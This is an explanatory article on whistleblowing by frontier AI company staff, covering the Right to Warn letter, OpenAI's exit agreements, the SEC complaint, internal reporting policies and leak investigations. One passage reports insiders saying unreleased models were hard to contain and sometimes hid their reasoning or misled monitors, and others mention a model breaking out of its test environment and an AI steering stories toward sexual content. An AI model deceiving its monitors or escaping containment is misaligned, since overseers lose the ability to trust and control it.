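# Whistleblowing by AI company staff about safety: the 2025 cases and the role of regulation

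## What whistleblowing means at an AI company

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger at an organisation by a current or former worker, made to someone able to act on it. The practice is old in government and finance but newer at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of two of these companies publicly asked for the freedom to warn about the risks of their work. In 2025 others took safety concerns outside their companies, a few under their own names and more anonymously through the press. In May of that year US senators introduced a bill to protect such people, and in September California passed a law.

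### The definition and its edges

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. Researchers still use this definition. The practice need not break a law, as long as the person disclosing it thinks the organisation has no right to do it. Near and Miceli accepted that the people in charge may see nothing wrong. The whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to persuade someone who has it. An internal auditor whose job is to report misconduct can still be a whistleblower. By the same reasoning, so can a safety researcher whose employer dismisses a test result.

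Scholars disagree about who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures to outsiders, while Near and Miceli included complaints made inside the organisation. The textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* requires contacting someone the whistleblower is not authorised to contact, which would exclude an engineer who rings the company's own hotline. The wider sense suits AI companies better, because staff often raise a concern internally and then take the same concern outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, lists the example of Shane Jones at Microsoft. In 2024 Jones reported, first within the company and then to regulators and the public, that Microsoft's AI image generator produced violent and harmful content. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones kept working there.

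Leaking means releasing confidential information without permission, whatever the reason. A leak may expose no wrongdoing, as when someone reveals a launch date. But someone who leaks a memo about a skipped safety test is also blowing the whistle, though the company may see only the leak. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists media leaks as misconduct, alongside violations of AI safety policy.

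The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, shows how hard it can be to distinguish whistleblowing from leaking. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. By Aschenbrenner's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the board a memo after a serious security incident, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep its secrets from foreign spies. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Mowshowitz stressed that this was one side's story, though OpenAI had not contested it in the week or more since Aschenbrenner told it. If the account is accurate, his memo was internal whistleblowing, and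 sharing the document was barely a leak.

Open dissent means publicly disagreeing with the direction of the company or the industry while staying in the job. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signatories were asking for a change of policy, which requires no secret information.

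Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Nolan's headline, resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote on leaving that neither company was acting responsibly. Near and Miceli borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up). Coxon did both, but a resignation statement is whistleblowing only if it discloses a wrongful practice or a danger to someone who can act. Journalists often use the word more loosely. A headline the following week, in Martindale (2026), *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, featured an "Anthropic whistleblower" who warned that AI could "kill us all" by 2030.

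Ordinary criticism goes through normal channels and concerns decisions the company is entitled to make. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described colleagues bringing her into product launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay the launch. Near and Miceli would not call that whistleblowing, because they excluded suggestions for improving legitimate activities.

Some cases are hard to classify. AIWI's list includes Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over research on the risks of large language models, the type of system behind chatbots. Researchers anywhere could study those risks, but only someone inside Google could report how the company had treated the research.

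### Disclosed facts and expert warnings

People called AI whistleblowers make two kinds of statement. One discloses a hidden fact, such as a skipped test or a model breaking out of its test environment. A regulator can ask for the records and find out whether it happened. The other is an expert warning that the technology is too dangerous or that the company is moving too fast. This is a judgement that records can't settle, and people with the same information may disagree about it.

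The replies to Coxon's resignation included both warnings and facts about Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. People outside the companies had given similar warnings. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate deserves extra weight if it rests on things he has seen at work, but a reader cannot tell how much it does. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is a fact about the company, and a legislator could ask Anthropic's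 executives about it.

Fact and judgement can be harder to separate in anonymous accounts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke in November 2026 about models that the two companies had built but not released. They said that the models were far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced of them sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Test logs could confirm or refute these factual claims. Other statements were judgements, such as the view of some insiders that companies should stop training new models, or the fear that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.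 Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Confidentiality restricts employees much more in sharing facts than in giving warnings. In a 2024 comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that staff at frontier developers had always been free to discuss catastrophic risk in public, even with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit. But if Achiam was roughly right, employees can most safely make the claims that outsiders are least able to check.

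### What only insiders know

Frontier developers know the most about the capabilities and risks of their own models, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared for the state's governor. The report compares them with tobacco and energy companies. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking while privately funding research that confirmed them. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

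The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because outsiders could study smokers and the atmosphere for themselves but cannot study a model that its developer has not released. Independent scientists had published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by 1954, and academic climate projections agreed with energy companies' internal ones. By late 2026, unreleased AI models mattered a great deal. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and that unreleased models were responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

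Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described a more routine problem. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for dealing with dangerous capabilities in its models, was well drafted. But the company is under commercial pressure, and the staff who carry out the procedure may not get enough time to do it properly. The public has no good way to find out if this happens, and Hilton wrote that an employee who notices can turn only to the company itself.

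Besides relying on whistleblowers, governments can require audits, safety tests before release and incident reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not done so. They expected insiders to remain an important source even if it did, because often only the people who built a model have the information and expertise to recognise its risks.

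### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower laws commonly cover reports that an employer has broken the law, but many of the harms that AI employees worry about would come from conduct that no law clearly forbids. The legal researchers Bullock and Arnold illustrated this gap with an imaginary case. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine internal evaluation then finds that users who bypass its restrictions can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade and publicly misrepresents the test results.

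It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal. After a disaster, a prosecutor might win a conviction under one of the broader criminal statutes, but an employee has to decide whether to report before any disaster happens. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting the results in confidence to a government agency would have any legal recourse under the law as it stood in mid-2025. An employee who knows that may well keep quiet. The false public statements are probably the closest thing to a recognised offence. If the company had said nothing about its results, the employee would have even weaker grounds for alleging one.

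One way to close the gap is to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. US federal employees already have this protection when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and railroad workers have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would extend this kind of protection to AI. SB 53, the California law from that September, also protects some reports of danger.

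Bullock and Arnold thought, however, that the words "substantial and specific" in a danger standard would probably leave fears of highly speculative future harm unprotected. An employee who reports the cyberattack evaluation has a good case for meeting that standard. The case is much weaker for an employee who reports only a belief that superintelligence will end badly, even if the belief is well informed.

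### The Right to Warn letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024, AI company employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they focus on lawbreaking, while regulation does not yet cover many of the risks that worried them. They also said that companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and safeguards, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. The letter followed weeks of controversy over exit agreements that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company.

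Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

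The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested financial benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
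3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their fourth request, the signatories asked that employees remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that, once it did, staff should use it first.

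OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. A company hotline partly meets the second request, but the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent body. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

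Critics soon remarked on how little the letter disclosed. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the technology newsletter Platformer warned readers not to expect startling allegations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the letter's organisers, had made one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their general fears to particular products or decisions, but acknowledged that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

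That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nanda said he had signed even though he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He wanted the protection to exist before anyone needed it, and to make clear that the demand was not only about OpenAI. By the definition above, the letter was mostly open dissent, since its signatories were asking for conditions that would let employees disclose facts later.

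The fourth request drew the sharpest objection. Achiam called it "obviously crazy" to let safety staff release confidential information on their own judgement, because the information could be dangerous and product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Askell replied that, in her experience, colleagues kept consulting people they trusted to be reasonable. Mowshowitz supported the first three requests but thought the fourth went too far as written, and preferred a regulator that could hear such concerns in confidence.

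US legislators moved closer to Mowshowitz's position than to the signatories'. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* credits the episode with influencing both the federal bill and SB 53. Yet in Bullock and Arnold's reading, the federal bill would protect employees who report danger within the company or to appropriate government officials, but not those who go to the press.

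## Exit agreements, internal reporting policies and leak investigations

A company has a good deal of influence over whether a concern reaches a government official or a journalist. It writes the contracts staff sign when they join and when they leave, and it runs the internal channels many of them use first. If information gets out anyway, the company can search its own systems for the source.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

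Frontier developers normally have new staff sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal confidential information. Until May 2024 OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. The public learned of this because Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign.

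Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, with a focus on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. He wrote that he was increasingly concerned the company was putting speed ahead of safety, but did not mention the agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had turned it down, and that this meant giving up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. According to AIWI, news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He still could not speak freely, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

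The threat was the loss of vested equity, a stake in the company that an employee has already earned. Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, as Business Insider noted. Under OpenAI's separation letter, departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to an excerpt from the news site Vox that the blogger Hasnain reproduced. The exit paperwork barred them for life from criticising OpenAI. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper as writing that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

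Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to enforce the terms, but an employee who had 60 days to decide, with perhaps most of the family's savings at stake, could not wait for a ruling.

The secrecy clause also kept signatories from warning colleagues who had not yet left. Mowshowitz believed that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, and a LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl suggested that more than 500 people may have done so. For years, outsiders could not tell whether former OpenAI staff kept quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

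Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and by Piper's account OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. The company then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo kept his equity despite refusing to sign. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where it had made the same promise in return.

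Altman also wrote of the equity provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Within days Vox obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the provision. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept, because he had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day condition in plain language.

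OpenAI's promises bound only OpenAI. The legal publication Lawfare, which AIWI cites, pointed out that the law still allowed any other frontier developer to propose equally broad terms.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The argument in May was about former staff criticising OpenAI in public. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers made the more serious allegation that the company's contracts also discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the government. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has rules against agreements that deter employees from raising concerns with regulators.

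The Washington Post (2024) obtained a seven-page letter to the commission about the complaint, in which the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal. This is an advocate's view, and no public ruling has tested it.

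Five senators wrote to Altman the same month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Grassley (2024), the senator who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids employers to punish someone for making. Grassley also asked how many employees had made requests to disclose information to federal authorities. Employees who made such requests presumably thought they needed permission to contact a regulator.

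It is not publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal reporting policy, which referred staff to federal agencies that receive whistleblower reports.

### Anthropic's and Meta's agreements

Anthropic had put similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After a public discussion of the terms in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had already signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them.

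The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, later surveyed companies about clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks, and published the answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic said its agreements contained no such restrictions. Google and OpenAI said they had clauses limiting public disclosure, but none limiting reports within the company or to regulators. OpenAI added that it now used non-disparagement clauses only where both sides had agreed to them. The institute cannot check these answers against the contracts.

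Meta has gone further than the others and enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. In 2025 Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and won an emergency ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily when she left and must abide by it. The British member of Parliament Louise Haigh accused the company of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams. In 2026 Wynn-Williams's lawyer said that he too was barred from promoting the book.

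Wynn-Williams worked on public policy and her dispute is not about AI safety, but it shows AI staff at Meta what could happen to them under such a contract. Meta's defence would be stronger if the agreement covered only confidential information, but a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that are already public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US National Labor Relations Board has ruled overbroad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses at Meta illegal.

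### How OpenAI handles an internal report

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is the most detailed whistleblowing policy that any frontier developer has published. The first public version, from October 2024, was three pages long, and the version that replaced it in January 2026 is thirteen (OpenAI, 2026).

The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It does not list former employees, but an appendix for the European Union adds them there, along with job applicants, shareholders and others whom EU law protects. A person who reports must act in good faith, which OpenAI defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. A report can therefore qualify even if it turns out to be wrong, unless the person knew it was false.

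What happens next depends on whether the company treats the report as "misconduct" or as an "AI safety concern". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and includes intentional violations of OpenAI's own AI safety policies. Staff can report it to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or one of the security teams, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI then aims to follow these steps:

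1. It acknowledges the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to an investigation team, and it may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.
3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then settles the outcome with the appropriate manager.
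5. The company gives the person who reported an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells them when the matter is resolved.
6. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI encourages staff to raise AI safety concerns first in ordinary work discussions. These concerns include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing, weak safeguards and failures to comply with its Preparedness Framework, and judging them can require a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable raising a concern this way, or who thinks a problem needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

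Compliance and subject experts then consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If satisfied, they may leave the matter there. Otherwise they can take it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety and security committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but gives the two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct reports.

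It makes some sense to treat safety concerns and misconduct differently. Engineers disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate, and an investigator trained to look for fraud is poorly qualified to decide who is right. But the two can be hard to tell apart. If a team skips a test that the Preparedness Framework requires, that is misconduct if the team did it intentionally and a safety concern if it didn't. An employee who notices that the test is missing may not know why, yet the reason determines whether anyone investigates.

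OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report concerns, and threatens to discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates. It says that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify someone who reports anonymously. Under the company's policy, staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first.

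AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy fully or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations the nonprofit had made on the earlier version. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when those recommendations arrived. AIWI's main remaining worry was that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding beyond what statutes already require. Most American technology workers have at-will contracts, which let the employer dismiss them without cause, and an internal policy does not usually override that. AIWI also found no way for an employee to appeal an outcome, and no commitment to some steps SB 53 requires, such as monthly progress updates.

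The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. OpenAI has reduced this conflict by giving Compliance the central role, though AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives. An internal report is still the quickest way to get an ordinary bug in a safety test fixed. The advice to avoid internal channels applies more strongly to complaints about a senior executive or a product launch that the leadership wants.

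### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025 Anthropic became the second frontier developer to publish a reporting policy. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has other internal policies on lawbreaking and general misconduct, which it has not published.

Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed a commitment to check compliance through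 monitoring and internal and external reviews, which no other frontier developer had made publicly. Anthropic had not explained what it would measure.

The officer will usually understand a technical complaint better than a compliance department would. But many complaints about the framework will concern decisions the officer made or approved, and sending those to the president keeps them within the company's leadership. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to add more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help employees who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone yet.

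### The campaign for publication

When AIWI started its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its internal reporting policy. The campaign's more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, academics and legal experts, asked companies to publish first their policies and then figures on how well their reporting systems work, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish yearly statistics on internal reports.

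A year later, Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have joined OpenAI in publishing its internal reporting policy, and neither company had released regular figures. AIWI described Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That description seems generous, because SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, was due to take effect within two weeks.

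Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies by July 2026. When the Future of Life Institute asked Google for a public policy, Google cited its public code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but the institute did not accept the code as one. Meta answered that its full policy is available to all its personnel and that its code of conduct summarises it. Meta is also writing a procedure under which all reports of catastrophic risk would ultimately reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These answers do not explain why outsiders should not read the full documents. Describing who receives a complaint, and how soon they must answer it, does not reveal how to train a model.

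European rules encourage companies to publish their whistleblower protection policies but do not require it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, one example of a healthy risk culture is that companies inform workers every year of their whistleblower protection policy and make it readily available to them, "such as by publishing it on their website". A company could do this on an internal website without making the policy public.

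### What the policy scores measure

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. The four highest-scoring companies did well on reporting channels and AI-specific protections, but badly on checking whether their systems work.

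| Company | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Checks on the system | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and the French company Mistral 0.5 each, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a zero may mean that a company has a policy and keeps it private. Mistral, for instance, states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

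The small gaps between the top three scores mean little. Google's score rests largely on its own survey answers, while OpenAI's policy is public and outsiders can find fault with it. A company can therefore score as well by describing its policy as by publishing it. Some marks are also hard to reconcile with the documents. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy expressly offers this through the Integrity Line. It received full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, even though AIWI had found no separate process for them in the same policy.

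The marks for single items are more useful than the totals. OpenAI scored only 2 for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived regulators, outside evaluators or the public, or has suppressed safety results. In the accompanying survey, Anthropic and Meta listed misleading statements about AI capabilities among the concerns their policies explicitly cover, but OpenAI did not. Bullock and Arnold imagined a company that misrepresents the results of a cyberattack evaluation. An OpenAI employee could probably still report such a case as a safety concern or a breach of the law, but would have to work out which category it fell under.

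No company scored above zero for tracking how effective its reporting system is, and Meta's score of 2 for checks on the system comes entirely from its staff training. The scores also do not reflect how a company treats people who speak up. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable as written but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

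### Leak investigations and the case for confidentiality

Employees who distrust the internal channels may go to a journalist, and the company may then try to identify them. In February 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT for this purpose. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the team gave the system access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and then fed it published news articles. The system compared each article with the internal material to identify which employees had access to the leaked information.

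The report relied on a single anonymous source, and AIWI lists no dismissal resulting from the tool's use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency, and legal scholars asked whether the practice complied with California labour law. AIWI cited the case as evidence that whistleblowers need legal protection and cannot rely on company promises.

Companies have long searched email to find leakers. A language model reduces the work involved and can match a paraphrase that a keyword search would miss. The search still identifies only possible sources, so an employee who read the same document and told nobody may fall under suspicion. A match also does not show whether the leak exposed wrongdoing.

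The tool also makes it riskier for staff to follow OpenAI's own reporting advice. The company encourages them to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, many of which leave a written record. Discussions on Slack do not have the anonymity that OpenAI promises for the Integrity Line. If a concern later appears in the press, a search of the written record will identify the people who raised it internally, whether or not they spoke to a reporter.

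The companies do have good reasons to keep secrets. In a statement accompanying its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It argued that its technology has implications for US national security, so confidentiality agreements should still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. A leak could also give a competitor, for free, a training method that may have cost a great deal to develop.

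The security argument has become stronger as models have improved. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them. An employee who leaked the evidence to show how dangerous the model was might let attackers exploit the flaws before anyone had fixed them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of a successor, Fable 5, within days of its public release.

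Leaks can also make people inside the company less candid, as Achiam argued in objecting to the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI's policy commits the company to protecting "robust and good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate". But surveillance can also make staff less candid. A researcher who knows that the security team can use an AI model to search every message has a reason not to write down that a test looked wrong.

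Trade secrets and security justify restricting technical details, but not forbidding former staff to criticise the company. They are also weak grounds for keeping a concern from a regulator that can hold the details in confidence, and OpenAI accepts that exception. The hardest case is an employee who has told both the company and the authorities about a danger and seen neither act. OpenAI's appendix for the European Union notes that the law there may protect such an employee who goes to the press. The policy contains no equivalent for staff in the United States.

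## Staff who spoke under their own names

Nearly all the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who criticised their employer under their own names in 2025 and 2026 had already resigned, or resigned in the same statement. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is the clearest exception. These critics used posts on X, newspaper essays and, in one case, a court filing. Whistleblowers from Meta instead took their evidence to regulators, the courts and Congress.

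### Former OpenAI staff in 2025

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, first leading product safety and later evaluating dangerous capabilities. He left in November 2024 and announced it on X the following January, writing that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He believed that no company knew how to align advanced AI, and that even a careful developer would feel pressure to speed up because its rivals could cut corners. He asked the companies to say openly what regulation would stop this. Adler offered no documents and made no allegation about a particular product, and OpenAI announced no change in response.

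Adler's essay in the *New York Times* on 28 October was much more specific. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems connected with ChatGPT, and that it would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Adler explained why the company had originally banned erotica. In 2021, his team found that players of a text adventure game built on OpenAI's technology were using it for sexual fantasies, some involving children, and that the AI sometimes steered the story that way itself. One analysis classed over 30 percent of conversations in the game as explicitly lewd.

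Adler doubted that OpenAI had solved the mental health problems and asked it to prove that it had, though he did not object in principle to erotica for adults. The company had reported the day before that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning, and 0.07 percent showed signs of psychosis or mania. Adler pointed out that without figures from earlier months, nobody could tell whether things had improved. He wanted OpenAI to publish such numbers regularly, perhaps every quarter.

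OpenAI could have met this request within months, and outsiders could have checked whether it had. The company did not commit to it at the time. In December it postponed the erotica feature to early 2026, saying it first needed to get better at estimating users' ages. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the feature internally, lost her job in January over a discrimination allegation that she denies, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

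Adler was also one of twelve former employees who, in April 2025, asked a federal judge in California to accept a friend-of-the-court brief about their concerns in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Such briefs come from people who are not parties to the case. Musk wanted the court to block the company's plan to free its for-profit business from the control of its founding nonprofit. Several of the twelve, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, had signed the Right to Warn letter.

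They argued that a nonprofit without control of OpenAI could not carry out its mission of making sure AI benefits humanity. They recalled Altman stressing at a company meeting in 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was paramount, and said staff had commonly cited the structure to job candidates as a reason to choose OpenAI over its rivals. In a separate declaration, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about the non-disparagement agreements. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the twelve were relying largely on memory. But a court can check memories of a meeting against recordings and other witnesses, which it cannot do with a forecast.

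OpenAI responded that its nonprofit would remain. In May it dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. The company attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal power over the restructuring. In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former employees had also asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. The brief was therefore one of several sources of pressure, and probably not the main one. The attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October, and Delaware's conditions included a board safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model.

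In June two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long compilation called "The OpenAI Files". Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of it had already appeared in the press. The former staff quoted in the compilation were more senior than Adler. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati had reportedly told colleagues in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had reportedly expressed a similar view. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on aligning superintelligence, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety culture had taken "a back seat to shiny products".

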